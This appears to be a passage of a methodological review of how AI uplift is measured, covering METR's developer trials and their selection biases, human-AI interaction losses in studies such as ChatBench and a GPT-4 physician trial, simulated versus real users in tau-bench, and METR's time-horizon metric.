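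In METR's surveys, 30% to 50% of the developers who did take part said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. Another compared going back to working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Six of them take 100 minutes each without AI and 105 minutes with it. The other four take 200 minutes each without AI and only 80 with it. The result of a trial depends on which tasks the developer submits:

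| Tasks submitted | Total minutes without AI | Total minutes with AI | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 1,400 | 950 | −32% |
| The first six and two of the others | 1,000 | 790 | −21% |
| Only the first six | 600 | 630 | +5% |

If the developer holds back all four tasks with large gains, a real saving of 32% looks like a slowdown of 5%. This happens even if the random assignment is fair and every recorded time is accurate. Recruiting more developers who behave the same way would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the estimate.

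The example assumes that the developer knows which tasks AI helps with most. If developers held back tasks on which they wrongly expected large time savings, the trial's estimate would be closer to the truth. But developers in the first trial had some idea of where AI would help, and TFD's reanalysis suggests that those in the second did too.

### How much the effect varied

TFD estimated a 12% saving on tasks where developers had forecast, before random assignment, that AI would save at least an hour, and a 5% saving on the rest. This fits METR's explanation, since removing tasks with high expected savings would lower the average saving.

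However, TFD chose the one-hour threshold after some experimentation, because it made the difference larger. The threshold also favours long tasks. A task that a developer expects to take ten hours without AI and nine with it counts as having a large expected saving, but one expected to take 50 minutes without AI and five with it does not, although AI would save a much larger share of the time.

TFD also estimated a separate effect for each developer, using a regression of the form

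log Tᵢⱼ = α + aⱼ + (β + bⱼ)·AIᵢⱼ + δ·log Fᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ.

This model adds two terms to METR's regression for the first trial. The term aⱼ measures how much faster or slower developer j generally is than the others, and bⱼ measures how much more or less than average AI helps that developer. The average saving was 7%, and the largest for any developer was 25%. The 25% is probably partly luck, because it is the most extreme of many uncertain estimates.

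TFD then made a rough guess at what the trial would have found without selection effects, assuming that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing:

1. The difference between the two kinds of task is 7 percentage points (12 − 5). Adding it to the overall saving of 6% gives 13% for the missing tasks. The average of 6% and 13% is 9.5%.
2. The missing developers are assumed to resemble the one with the largest saving. The same adjustment for missing tasks raises that developer's 25% to 32%, and the average of the two is 28.5%.
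3. Averaging 9.5% and 28.5% gives 19%. TFD reports 20%, and the small difference is probably due to rounding.

TFD deliberately chose values that favour a large speedup and does not offer 20% as a best guess. Its assumption that half the tasks are missing is also stronger than METR's evidence supports. METR's figure of 30% to 50% is the share of developers who held back some tasks, and the share of tasks held back could be much smaller. METR thinks selection affects only a minority of developers and tasks.

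But the overall saving could exceed 20%, because AI may help with the missing tasks far more than with any that developers submitted. On a task that takes two hours instead of 20, AI saves 90% of the time. If such tasks would make up 10% of a developer's working hours without AI, and AI saves 6% of the time on everything else, the overall saving is about 14%. If they would make up 30%, it is about 31%. The trial cannot show which figure is closer to the truth, because it has no data on the tasks that developers held back.

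### Lower pay and unfinished tasks

METR thinks developers became more selective mainly because they expected more from AI, but the pay cut probably contributed. At the earlier rate of $150 an hour, some might have accepted the inconvenience of working without AI. The increase in refusals therefore doesn't reliably measure how much more useful AI had become. People may also refuse to give up AI because it makes work easier, even if it doesn't make them faster.

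Another problem was that some developers were less likely to finish a task if METR had randomly assigned it to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. This can hide a speedup from AI if developers abandon the tasks that are going slowly. For example, if three tasks would take one, two and nine hours without AI and the developer abandons the longest, the average recorded time without AI is 1.5 hours instead of four.

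METR's regression can correct for part of this bias because it adjusts for how long developers expected each task to take. If the developer had forecast nine hours for the abandoned task, the regression would account for the remaining tasks being easier. It could not do so if the developer had forecast two hours and the task had been harder than expected.

METR considers unfinished tasks a less serious problem than the missing developers and the tasks that developers never submitted. All three probably make AI look less helpful than it is, so METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimate.

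### Recording time when agents run in the background

The recorded times were themselves unreliable for developers who worked on other tasks while an agent ran.

Suppose a developer starts an agent on task A, spends 40 minutes on task B while it runs, and then takes 20 minutes to check the agent's work. If the developer reports an hour for A and 40 minutes for B, the same 40 minutes count twice, and AI looks less helpful than it was. Reporting only 20 minutes for A avoids this, but it can make AI look more helpful than it was. If METR disallowed AI on B and the developer kept stopping to look at the agent, B would take longer, and the comparison would wrongly treat that delay as part of the time B normally takes without AI.

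In the second case, using AI on one task affects the result of another, which researchers call interference. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running trials of how AI affects human performance in fields such as software, biology and cybersecurity. From the interviews, they identified nine problems, including interference. They judge that interference also occurs in other kinds of trials, but that the standard remedies are inadequate when people use language models. They say the same about choosing a suitable comparison group, which is difficult when so many people already use AI in their everyday work.

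An AI product can change during a trial, which is the only problem that Paskov and colleagues class as specific to language models. A company may release a new version or alter its safety filters, so that people who join late use a different tool from those who joined early. One remedy is to keep the same version of the model throughout. METR instead let developers use the latest tools, which is closer to how people work, but its estimate may be an average over several tools of different quality.

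### When AI changes which tasks people do

Developers also told METR that AI had changed the kinds of tasks they attempted and the quality of their work. For example, they might write more tests or documentation with AI. Comparing the time spent on a task doesn't measure the value of these changes.

In *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026), METR distinguishes between uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in the value of the work. These can differ greatly when people switch to tasks that AI makes easier. In another invented example, a developer without AI spends an eight-hour day adding a feature to a program. With AI, the feature would take 6.4 hours, and a monitoring tool that would otherwise take 40 hours would take eight. The developer considers the tool worth one and a half times as much as the feature, so with AI the developer builds the tool instead.

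The uplift is 1.25 times on the old task (8 ÷ 6.4) and five times on the new one (40 ÷ 8), but the value of the day's work has risen by only half. The fivefold figure is too high because the developer would never have spent 40 hours on the monitoring tool without AI. The 1.25 figure is too low because it leaves out the benefit of being able to switch tasks.

One reason not to compare the trial directly with what people say about their own productivity is that their reports may measure something other than time. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, the median self-reported change was between 1.4 and 2 times, but this was a change in the value of their work rather than in the time a given task takes.

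### Alternative designs

METR lists several ways to reduce these problems. One is to randomize developers instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. Developers then cannot hold back particular tasks to avoid doing them without AI, and those working without AI have no agents to distract them.

Randomizing developers rather than tasks may lead more developers to refuse to take part, since they could lose AI for the whole trial instead of for half their tasks. It also makes the estimate less precise. If each developer works both with and without AI, differences in skill largely cancel out. If different people work under each condition, those differences add uncertainty, and giving each person more tasks does not remove it. The trial at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company, which randomized developers, had a wide confidence interval even with thousands of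 participants.

METR could also run shorter, more intensive trials and perhaps pay developers more, which might make them more willing to join, submit all their tasks and finish them. A short trial would miss delays that appear later, though, such as the time a developer needs to understand code that an agent wrote a month before. Higher pay also reduces how much work METR can study, since a budget that covers 300 hours at $50 an hour covers only 100 at $150.

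Another option is to give everyone the same fixed task, as most earlier trials did. Developers then cannot hold back the tasks on which AI helps most. But researchers lose the main advantage of METR's first trial, which was that people did real work on code they knew well. The result may also depend heavily on the task they choose. And if some participants have to work without AI, its most enthusiastic users may still refuse to join.

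*We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes avoiding that last problem by estimating how long each task would take without AI, then timing people who do it with the latest model. Its example task is writing a basic JavaScript interpreter, with a hypothetical estimate of 80 hours without AI. Testing each new model on 50 tasks that take an average of an hour each with AI would cost around $10,000. Using specialists such as AI researchers as participants might cost ten times as much.

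The weakness of this proposal is that any error in the estimate carries over to the result. If the interpreter would actually take 40 hours without AI, the calculated speedup is twice the true one. But the error does not affect a comparison between two models. If people need two hours with one model and one hour with another, they are twice as fast with the second, however long the task would take without AI.

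Phased rollouts, another solution that Paskov and colleagues collected, can use the same kind of comparison. An organization gives a new tool to some people before others, and researchers compare the groups in the meantime. Nobody has to give up a tool they already use. But if everyone already has an older AI tool, the comparison measures only how much the new one adds to it.

### A trial of two models on one task

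METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant used AI. METR randomly assigned each participant to either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, both Anthropic models. Each participant had eight hours of active human time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. A fine-tuning script is a program that trains an existing AI model further on new data.

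Participants using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours, which METR describes as a speedup of 1.8 times (8 ÷ 4.4). The figure is preliminary because METR published the pilot as a research note, a format for unpolished work that gets less review than its research posts.

This design avoids several of the problems in METR's second trial. Participants did not have to give up AI, so its most enthusiastic users had less reason to refuse to take part. They also could not choose which tasks to submit. Researchers can compare participants' progress after a given number of hours, so unfinished tasks also provide useful data. If a participant runs several agents at once, all the time they spend directing those agents still belongs to the same task.

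The speedup depends partly on when the two groups are compared. Suppose that people using the older model stopped making progress after five hours. Those using the newer model would still need 4.4 hours to match them. The speedup would be 1.8 times relative to the full eight hours, but only 1.1 times relative to the five hours that the first group needed. The performance of both groups throughout the eight hours is therefore more informative than a single ratio.

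The speedup also counts only active human time, so it does not show how much sooner the work was finished.

The pilot also cannot show how much faster either model made people than they would have been without AI. Let T₀ be the time a person would need to reach a given result without AI, T₁ the time with Opus 4.6, and T₂ the time with Fable 5. The speedup from Fable 5 compared with no AI is

T₀/T₂ = (T₀/T₁) × (T₁/T₂).

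The pilot estimates only the last term, at about 1.8. It would produce the same estimate whether Opus 4.6 made people twice as fast as they would be without AI or half as fast. With Fable 5, they would work at 3.6 times their speed without AI in the first case and 0.9 times in the second.

We cannot infer the effect of Opus 4.6 on one optimization task from METR's second trial, because the developers in that trial worked on their own projects with a variety of tools. The model's effect on those projects could be very different.

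The task may also have been unusually well suited to AI. An agent can change the script, time it, and keep the change if it helps, with little need for human judgement. A model that is much better at this task might have a smaller advantage on a large software project, where people have to decide whether a change is acceptable.

The speedup also does not show how much the people contributed. Fable 5 might have done better because it needed less help or because it made better use of the help it got. Separating these explanations requires comparing the results with those of the same models working on the task alone.

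## Experiments that compare the person, the model and the two together

To find out what a person adds to a model's work, or takes away from it, researchers need three scores on the same tasks: the person's alone (H), the model's alone (M), and the score of the two together (C). Uplift is C − H. The interaction loss is M − C, the part of the model's own performance that disappears when a person is in charge of using it. The two are related by

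C − H = (M − H) − (M − C).

Uplift is the model's lead over the person minus the interaction loss. A trial that only compares people with and without AI measures uplift but not the other two quantities. If it finds no uplift, the model may be no better than the person, or it may be much better but the interaction loss cancels its lead. In the physician trial described below, the median scores were 74% for physicians alone (H), 92% for the model alone (M) and 76% for physicians using the model (C). The model led by 18 points, but 16 of them were lost in the interaction, which left an uplift of two points.

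An interaction loss has at least three possible causes. People may leave out information that the model needs. They may get a good answer but reject or misread it. Or the model's test may have been easier than the person's task, for example because researchers gave the model a complete, well-worded question while the person had to work out what to ask. In that case M is too high a standard, and some of the loss comes from the difference between the two tasks.

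Most experiments with all three scores test a model that answers questions, not an agent. The tasks usually take minutes, and the person can often adopt the model's answer unchanged. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about long waits, repair time or reviewing a large piece of work. Missing information might matter less with an agent that can find it in the user's files, or more if the agent works for an hour on a wrong assumption. So the experiments can show that interaction losses happen and why, but we can't infer the size of those losses in agent work from quiz results.

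### Questions in the user's own words

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested people alone, models alone and the two together on 396 multiple-choice questions about mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The questions came from MMLU, a widely used test of language models. In the main study, 650 people recruited online each answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, which was either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. They earned a fixed $5 plus ten cents for each correct answer. Some had to try each question themselves before consulting the chatbot, while others could consult it immediately. To score the model alone, the researchers sent it each question with its answer options 50 times.

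In mathematics, people with GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone. Across all subjects, the gap between GPT-4o and Llama shrank when people used them. GPT-4o alone was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama alone, but people with GPT-4o were only nine points more accurate than people with Llama when they could consult the model immediately, and five points more accurate when they had to answer before consulting it.

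To find out why people missed questions the model could answer, Chang and colleagues looked at conversations in which a person using a model got a question wrong that the model had answered correctly all 50 times. There were more than 300 such conversations with GPT-4o. In 36% of them, the model gave the right answer but the person chose another. The model gave a wrong answer in 21% and no clear answer in 43%.

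The main reason seems to be that people asked a related but different question, and often left out information needed to solve the problem. Suppose someone has to decide which of four numbers could not round to 500, but asks the chatbot only how to round to the nearest hundred. Even after a perfect explanation, the person would still have to pick the answer.

These shares are approximate because Chang and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the conversations. They also report that in 69% of the failed conversations with GPT-4o, the person's first real prompt was not a close copy of the question. That figure would be more informative alongside the same figure for successful conversations, because people often rephrase questions without making the answers worse. People paid to answer someone else's questions may also write prompts less carefully than people who need the answers.

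The model's score when tested alone also depended on the test format. When Chang and colleagues made the models reply with a single letter, as some public leaderboards do, the models' scores differed from those of people using them by 21 points on average. When the models could reply freely, the difference was ten points. The single-letter format probably made the test harder for the model, because it left no room to work through a problem. An experiment can therefore overestimate or underestimate the interaction loss if it tests the model alone in a way that differs from how people use it.

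People sometimes did better than the model alone, too. With Llama, they were more accurate on 44% of questions and less accurate on 39%. With GPT-4o, they were more accurate on 15% and less accurate on 57%. When people had to answer before consulting a chatbot, they then corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. Most people therefore did better with the chatbot than without it, but many would have done better still by pasting in the question and accepting the reply.

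### Better models and faster programmers

In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked whether models with higher benchmark scores make programmers more productive. They had 243 people, mostly computer science students, complete as many short programming tasks as they could in 35 minutes. Some worked without AI, and the others used one of seven models, which either suggested code as the person typed or answered questions in a chat window. The models received the task description only if the programmer typed it in. The researchers chose this setup because a real programmer's intentions are also hidden from the model.

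Programmers without AI took 400 seconds per task on average. Those with GPT-3.5 took 78 seconds less, and those with CodeLlama-7b, the weakest model, took 10 seconds more. No model significantly changed the number of tasks people completed.

Better models tended to help users more, but not in proportion to their benchmark scores. The chat version of CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher than that of CodeLlama-7b on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, and its users finished tasks 22.8% faster than CodeLlama-7b's users. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but its users were only 8.3% faster than CodeLlama-34b's.

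The benefit should level off somewhat as models improve, because a better model does not remove the interaction overhead, but the study is too small to show how sharply. The 95% interval for the 22.8% gain runs from 2.8% to 38.7%, and the interval for the 8.3% gain runs from 11.2% slower to 24.6% faster, so the two overlap widely. Mozannar and colleagues also found no significant difference in time between GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. That comparison is even weaker evidence, because they added the GPT-4o group later instead of randomizing it with the others.

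The benchmark and the programmers' tasks were different, so the study can't show how much each cause contributed to the loss. Some evidence suggests that missing information mattered. Users of every model complained that it lacked context, and these complaints were not clearly less common with GPT-3.5, despite its much higher benchmark score. The results by type of task are harder to explain. AI seemed to reduce the time spent on data manipulation by 26% but to increase the time spent on algorithmic problems by 11%, even though those problems came from HumanEval itself. These models are now several generations old, and many current coding agents can read a project's files themselves, though a programmer still has to explain what the files don't contain.

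### Good answers that people reject

In some experiments, people see the AI's answer without having to ask for it. In one experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, participants read each review along with an AI system's verdict on it. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people shown the AI's verdict 69%. The AI and the participants saw the same reviews, so missing information cannot explain why the two together did worse than the AI alone. People must have overruled more correct verdicts than wrong ones.

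The same researchers ran a version with pictures of birds. The AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone reached 81%, and the two together reached 90%.

Both cases left room for improvement. If the person's errors and the AI's were independent, at least one of them would be correct on 88% of the reviews (1 − 0.27 × 0.45) and 95% of the birds (1 − 0.27 × 0.19). Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would reach those scores. People came close with the birds but not with the reviews.

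In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) suggest as an explanation that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. Their meta-analysis combined 370 results from 106 experiments, all of which reported scores for the person, the model and the two together. It expresses the results as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a correction for small samples.

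| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI against person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Person with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI usually helped people, but when the AI alone did better than the person alone, the two together did worse on average than the AI alone. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence in its answer made no significant difference.

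Using the better of the two measured scores as the baseline makes a loss slightly more likely, because that score is often the one that benefited more from luck, which sets the baseline a little too high. This bias is small in large experiments and probably cannot explain a loss as large as −0.54.

A more important limit is that about 85% of the results come from tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did slightly better than either alone (g = +0.19), although the interval of −0.09 to 0.48 includes zero. Software and other professional work is more like these creation tasks. The meta-analysis also leaves out tasks that a person or an AI cannot do alone, where working together might help most. The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so for current models the results are mainly of historical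 interest. But the experiments required people to judge whether to believe an answer they could not have produced themselves, and that judgement has become harder to avoid as models have improved.

### Physicians with GPT-4

The trial with physicians attracted attention because GPT-4 alone did much better than the physicians who had access to it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to use their usual reference sources either alone or with GPT-4. Each physician had an hour to complete up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had written them.

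Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. After adjustment, the difference was two percentage points, with a 95% interval from −4 to +8. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that this interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%. Its adjusted lead over physicians without GPT-4 was 16 points, but the interval was wide, from 2 to 30, because the researchers ran the model only three times on each of the six cases.

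All three causes of an interaction loss are plausible here. The researchers developed GPT-4's prompt through several versions and included the full text of the case. The physicians wrote their own prompts without training and may have given the model less information. They may also have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. *Augmentation or erosion?* emphasizes that the trial did not test either explanation.

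The scoring may also have made the test easier for GPT-4 than for the physicians. Physicians earned no points for findings they did not write down, and they had about ten minutes per case, while a model can list every relevant finding in seconds. If some physicians knew more than they had time to write, part of GPT-4's lead reflects how completely it filled in the form rather than how well it diagnosed the patient.

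Physicians with more practice using language models might benefit more from them, but this trial was too small to tell. Access to GPT-4 raised scores by an estimated five points (−7 to 16) among physicians who used language models more than monthly, and lowered scores by an estimated half a point (−8 to 7) among the rest. Goh and colleagues also warn against concluding that a model should diagnose patients alone. Clinicians had already selected and summarized the facts of each case, whereas in a hospital someone has to examine the patient and decide what to ask. The trial took place in late 2023, so the 92% score is weak evidence of what current models can do.

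### Novices in biology, on a computer and in a laboratory

Two experiments published in 2026 used newer models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Both compared biology novices who had these models with novices who had only the internet, but their results were very different.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices problems that people can solve at a computer. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The researchers had scores from experts working without models on four benchmarks, and the novices with models did better than the experts on three of them. Yet the models alone often did better than the novices using them, as GPT-4 had done in the physicians' trial.

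The size of this uplift is uncertain. Ten people completed the written and multiple-choice problems, alternating between working with and without models in a fixed pattern instead of a random one. Another 47 completed the longer programming problems, usually one each. The paper also describes a roughly fourfold improvement on a single benchmark as the most extreme case, which is hard to reconcile with an overall figure of 4.16. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so novices who took longer had an advantage.

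According to Zhang and colleagues, the novices did worse than the models alone because they used the models poorly. This is plausible for the multiple-choice problems, where the models alone received the same questions as the novices. On one of the longer problems, the comparison favored the novices, who had a relevant research paper that the researchers did not give to the models working alone.

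In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to groups after all of them had received four hours of training in using language models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on physical laboratory tasks without human guidance. The main outcome was the share who completed a core sequence of three tasks.

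Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with internet only (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with a considerable benefit or a considerable harm. One more success among those with models would have made the counts equal. The researchers planned the trial assuming success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the rates they saw, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

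Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in a Bayesian model, which they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that access to AI models makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of any benefit. Participants with access also tended to get further through each task. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of participants with access than without reached the step. These results suggest a modest benefit, but results from a method chosen after the fact are weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

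This trial has no score for the model alone, because a language model cannot do laboratory work by hand. The model's high scores come from written benchmarks, which are easier than the participants' task in that nobody has to carry out the answer. Experts also wrote the benchmark questions, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. Omitted information and misread answers could therefore also contribute to the gap between the benchmark scores and the participants' results, and the trial cannot separate these causes.

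On the one task where the researchers checked, participants who used the models more did not clearly do better. This is only weak evidence against poor prompting as an explanation, since people may use a model more when they are struggling. Between the second week and the eighth, participants with models came to think the models had helped them less, while those without models became more convinced that models would have helped.

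The contrast with Zhang and colleagues' result suggests that uplift is larger when the model's text is the finished work. A novice can complete a task on a computer by passing on a correct answer, but in a laboratory they must still carry out the instructions by hand. But the two experiments also differed in their participants, tasks and measures, so this comparison cannot show how much of the difference is due to manual work.

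### Simulated users compared with real ones

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so many evaluations of conversational agents use a second language model to play the user. These tests are closer to agent work than the quizzes above. In τ-bench, a simulated customer asks an agent to change or return an order, and the agent uses tools to update a shop's database. Automatic scoring checks whether the database is correct and whether the agent's replies contain the required information. The test needs a user because the agent can find out what the order should be only from the user. It remains to be shown whether an agent scores the same with a simulated user as with a real one.

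Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's score changes even between simulated users. They kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded on 67.0% of retail tasks when Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the customer and on 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

The researchers then had people from four countries play the customer on 18 of the tasks. They chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, based on how often the agent had succeeded in five attempts with a simulated user. The agent succeeded with users in the United States 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with the simulated user, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of attempts.

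The improvement on the hardest tasks may be partly due to how the researchers chose them. An agent that succeeds at a task 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing it five times in a row (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Some of the tasks labelled 0% were therefore probably easier than that, and the agent might also have done better on them in another five attempts with a simulated user. The choice of tasks cannot easily explain the drop from 60% to 39%, since 60% is already slightly below the agent's average over all the retail tasks. That drop is better evidence that simulated users are easier to serve, although it comes from only three tasks.

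The agent's success rate also varied widely among real users. It succeeded on 50.6% of tasks with white Americans who spoke Standard American English and on 39.4% with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. Differences between countries were not significant. Seshadri and colleagues found that the simulated scores were also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so much of this disparity would not appear in an evaluation with simulated users.

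*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), a larger comparison, suggests why simulated and real users produce different scores. It compares 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulated users were more alike and more cooperative than the people. They gave more information at the start and objected less often when a conversation went wrong. Many also rated the agent more favourably. Simulated users are therefore less likely to leave out information the model needs, the behaviour that caused most of the failures in the ChatBench conversations.

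Chang and colleagues found a similar problem and tried to correct it. They had GPT-4o play the participants in their study and compared its accuracy on each question with that of real people. When those people were using GPT-4o, the correlation was 0.41. The chatbot's score without a user correlated more strongly with their accuracy, at 0.49. The simulated user made too few human mistakes. After the researchers trained it on real conversations about other questions, its correlation with people's accuracy rose to 0.63.

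For people using Llama, training the simulator raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.65, but Llama's own score on a test with no user already had a correlation of 0.61, so the trained simulator was only slightly more informative. It was also trained on thousands of conversations about the same kind of question, so evaluators would probably have to collect conversations with real users before building a comparable simulator for a new kind of agent task.

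## Agents working alone on automatically scored tasks

Most evaluations of software agents leave out the user, which avoids the problem of simulating one. METR's time-horizon measurements are the best-known example, and their design shows what such tests can measure.

### Building and running the test

Researchers first choose the tasks. Kwa and colleagues used 170. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, a set of mostly technical tasks that take people between a minute and about 30 hours. Seven were machine-learning research problems meant to take an expert eight hours. The other 66, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password, take people only seconds. The researchers wrote these short tasks to measure early models such as GPT-2, which fail at anything longer.

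One medium-length task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another. The agent has to infer the conversion rules from example files. The task takes skilled people 56 minutes.

For each task, the researchers prepare an environment with instructions, any code or data the agent needs, and a scoring program. The agent works by typing commands and editing text. At least one person has to complete each task to check that the instructions are sufficient.

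METR then pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks in the same environment. It records their screens and gives them bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that two people complete in 40 and 90 minutes counts as one hour long (√(40 × 90) = 60). About 460 attempts at HCAST tasks produced 286 usable times. The researchers had to estimate the lengths of 21 tasks themselves.

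Leaving out failed attempts can make hard tasks look shorter than they are. METR encouraged people to give up on tasks they might not finish in a reasonable time. If the slower people give up, only the faster ones count toward the average.

The agent then attempts each task several times (eight in the original paper). The program scores each attempt, and the researchers count it as a success only if the score reaches a threshold based on human performance, so an attempt that gets most of the way to the threshold is a failure. For the eight-hour research problems, the threshold is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

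### From success rates to a time horizon

Agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. Kwa and colleagues describe this with a logistic curve:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here p is the agent's probability of success on a task that takes people time t. The researchers fit h and β to each agent's results. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The value of β determines how steeply p falls as tasks get longer.

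The formula is easier to use when written in terms of the odds of success. With natural logarithms, it becomes

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β.

A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of around 15 minutes. The first is about four times the second, which implies a β of about 1. If we round its 50% horizon to 60 minutes, the odds of success are simply 60 divided by the task's length in minutes:

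| Time the task takes people | Odds of success | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 1 hour | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 8 | 11% |

The two horizons are the task lengths in the 50% and 80% rows. An agent with a one-hour 50% horizon still fails one in five 15-minute tasks, but it sometimes completes a task that takes a person all day.

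On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, according to METR.

### What the design removes and supplies

No user takes part in METR's evaluation, so the agent's score does not suffer when a user words a request badly or rejects a correct answer. The agent also has no one to ask what an instruction means or to tell it that it has misunderstood.

Kwa and colleagues read 32 failed attempts by o1, an OpenAI model. In half of them, the agent had given up early or submitted its work without checking it. Someone watching might have corrected many of these failures by telling the agent to continue.

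None of METR's original tasks required the agent to cooperate or compete with anyone, whereas a programmer at work may have to find out what a manager wants or coordinate a change with another team. In most of the tasks, nothing changed unless the agent changed it, and a single mistake rarely ruined the attempt.

METR also does much of the preparation that a user would otherwise have to do. In the format-conversion task, someone has already collected the examples, set up the software and decided what output is correct. A programmer delegating the same job might discover only after reading the result that two of the rules were ambiguous. In a productivity trial, the time spent clarifying them would count as part of the task, whereas METR's researchers resolve such problems before the agent starts.

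### Contractors and maintainers

METR times people who are skilled but new to the task, and compares them to a new employee or a freelance contractor. Being new makes little difference on self-contained tasks, because there is not much background to know, but it matters much more for work on an existing project.

The 5- to 18-fold difference in completion time between contractors and maintainers comes from five issues that METR staff had resolved as part of their normal work on one repository. Kwa and colleagues also had three models attempt these issues. The models' success rates were consistent with their time horizons when task length was based on contractors' times, but lower than the horizons predicted when it was based on maintainers' much shorter times.

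At those ratios, an issue that takes a newcomer an hour would take a maintainer about three to 12 minutes, so a one-hour horizon could correspond to only a few minutes of a maintainer's work.

This matters for comparisons with METR's first developer trial, whose participants were maintainers and expected their tasks to take a little under two hours each without AI. If we mistake that estimate for a newcomer's time, the curve above predicts that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would complete about a third of the tasks alone. If newcomers would need 5 to 18 times as long, the tasks are about nine to 33 hours long on METR's scale, and the prediction falls to between 3% and 10%. An agent that can do so few of the tasks alone could easily waste a maintainer's time, even with a one-hour horizon.

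But the ratio may be smaller in other projects. The same model passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of the tasks in the earlier worked example, which came from two of the trial's repositories and took maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The curve predicts 43% if we use that time directly, 13% if we multiply it by 5, and 4% if we multiply it by 18. The unconverted prediction is much closer, perhaps because the maintainers' tests were an easier standard than METR's scoring programs, or because newcomers had less of a disadvantage in those projects. Five issues from one repository are enough to show that a person's familiarity with the code can change the measured length of a task several times over, but not to establish a general conversion rate.

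### Whether the tasks are realistic

The most common criticism of METR's tasks is that they are too unlike real work. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that workplace tasks are often connected to other tasks, that goals can change during the work, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good.

METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs. It has also found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. One study summarized in METR's *Notes* found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the code that passes a popular benchmark's tests.

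Kwa and colleagues tried to measure the effect of this difference. They listed 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources, a novel situation or the need to coordinate in real time, and gave each task a point for every feature it had. The tasks averaged 3.2 points and none scored above eight, whereas writing a good research paper would score between nine and 15. Among tasks of the same length, each additional point reduced the success rate by roughly 8%.

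However, agents improved about as quickly on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates in both groups rose by 40 percentage points. This suggests that unrealistic tasks inflate the horizon without greatly changing how fast it grows. The result is weaker evidence about the messiest work, which the test did not include.

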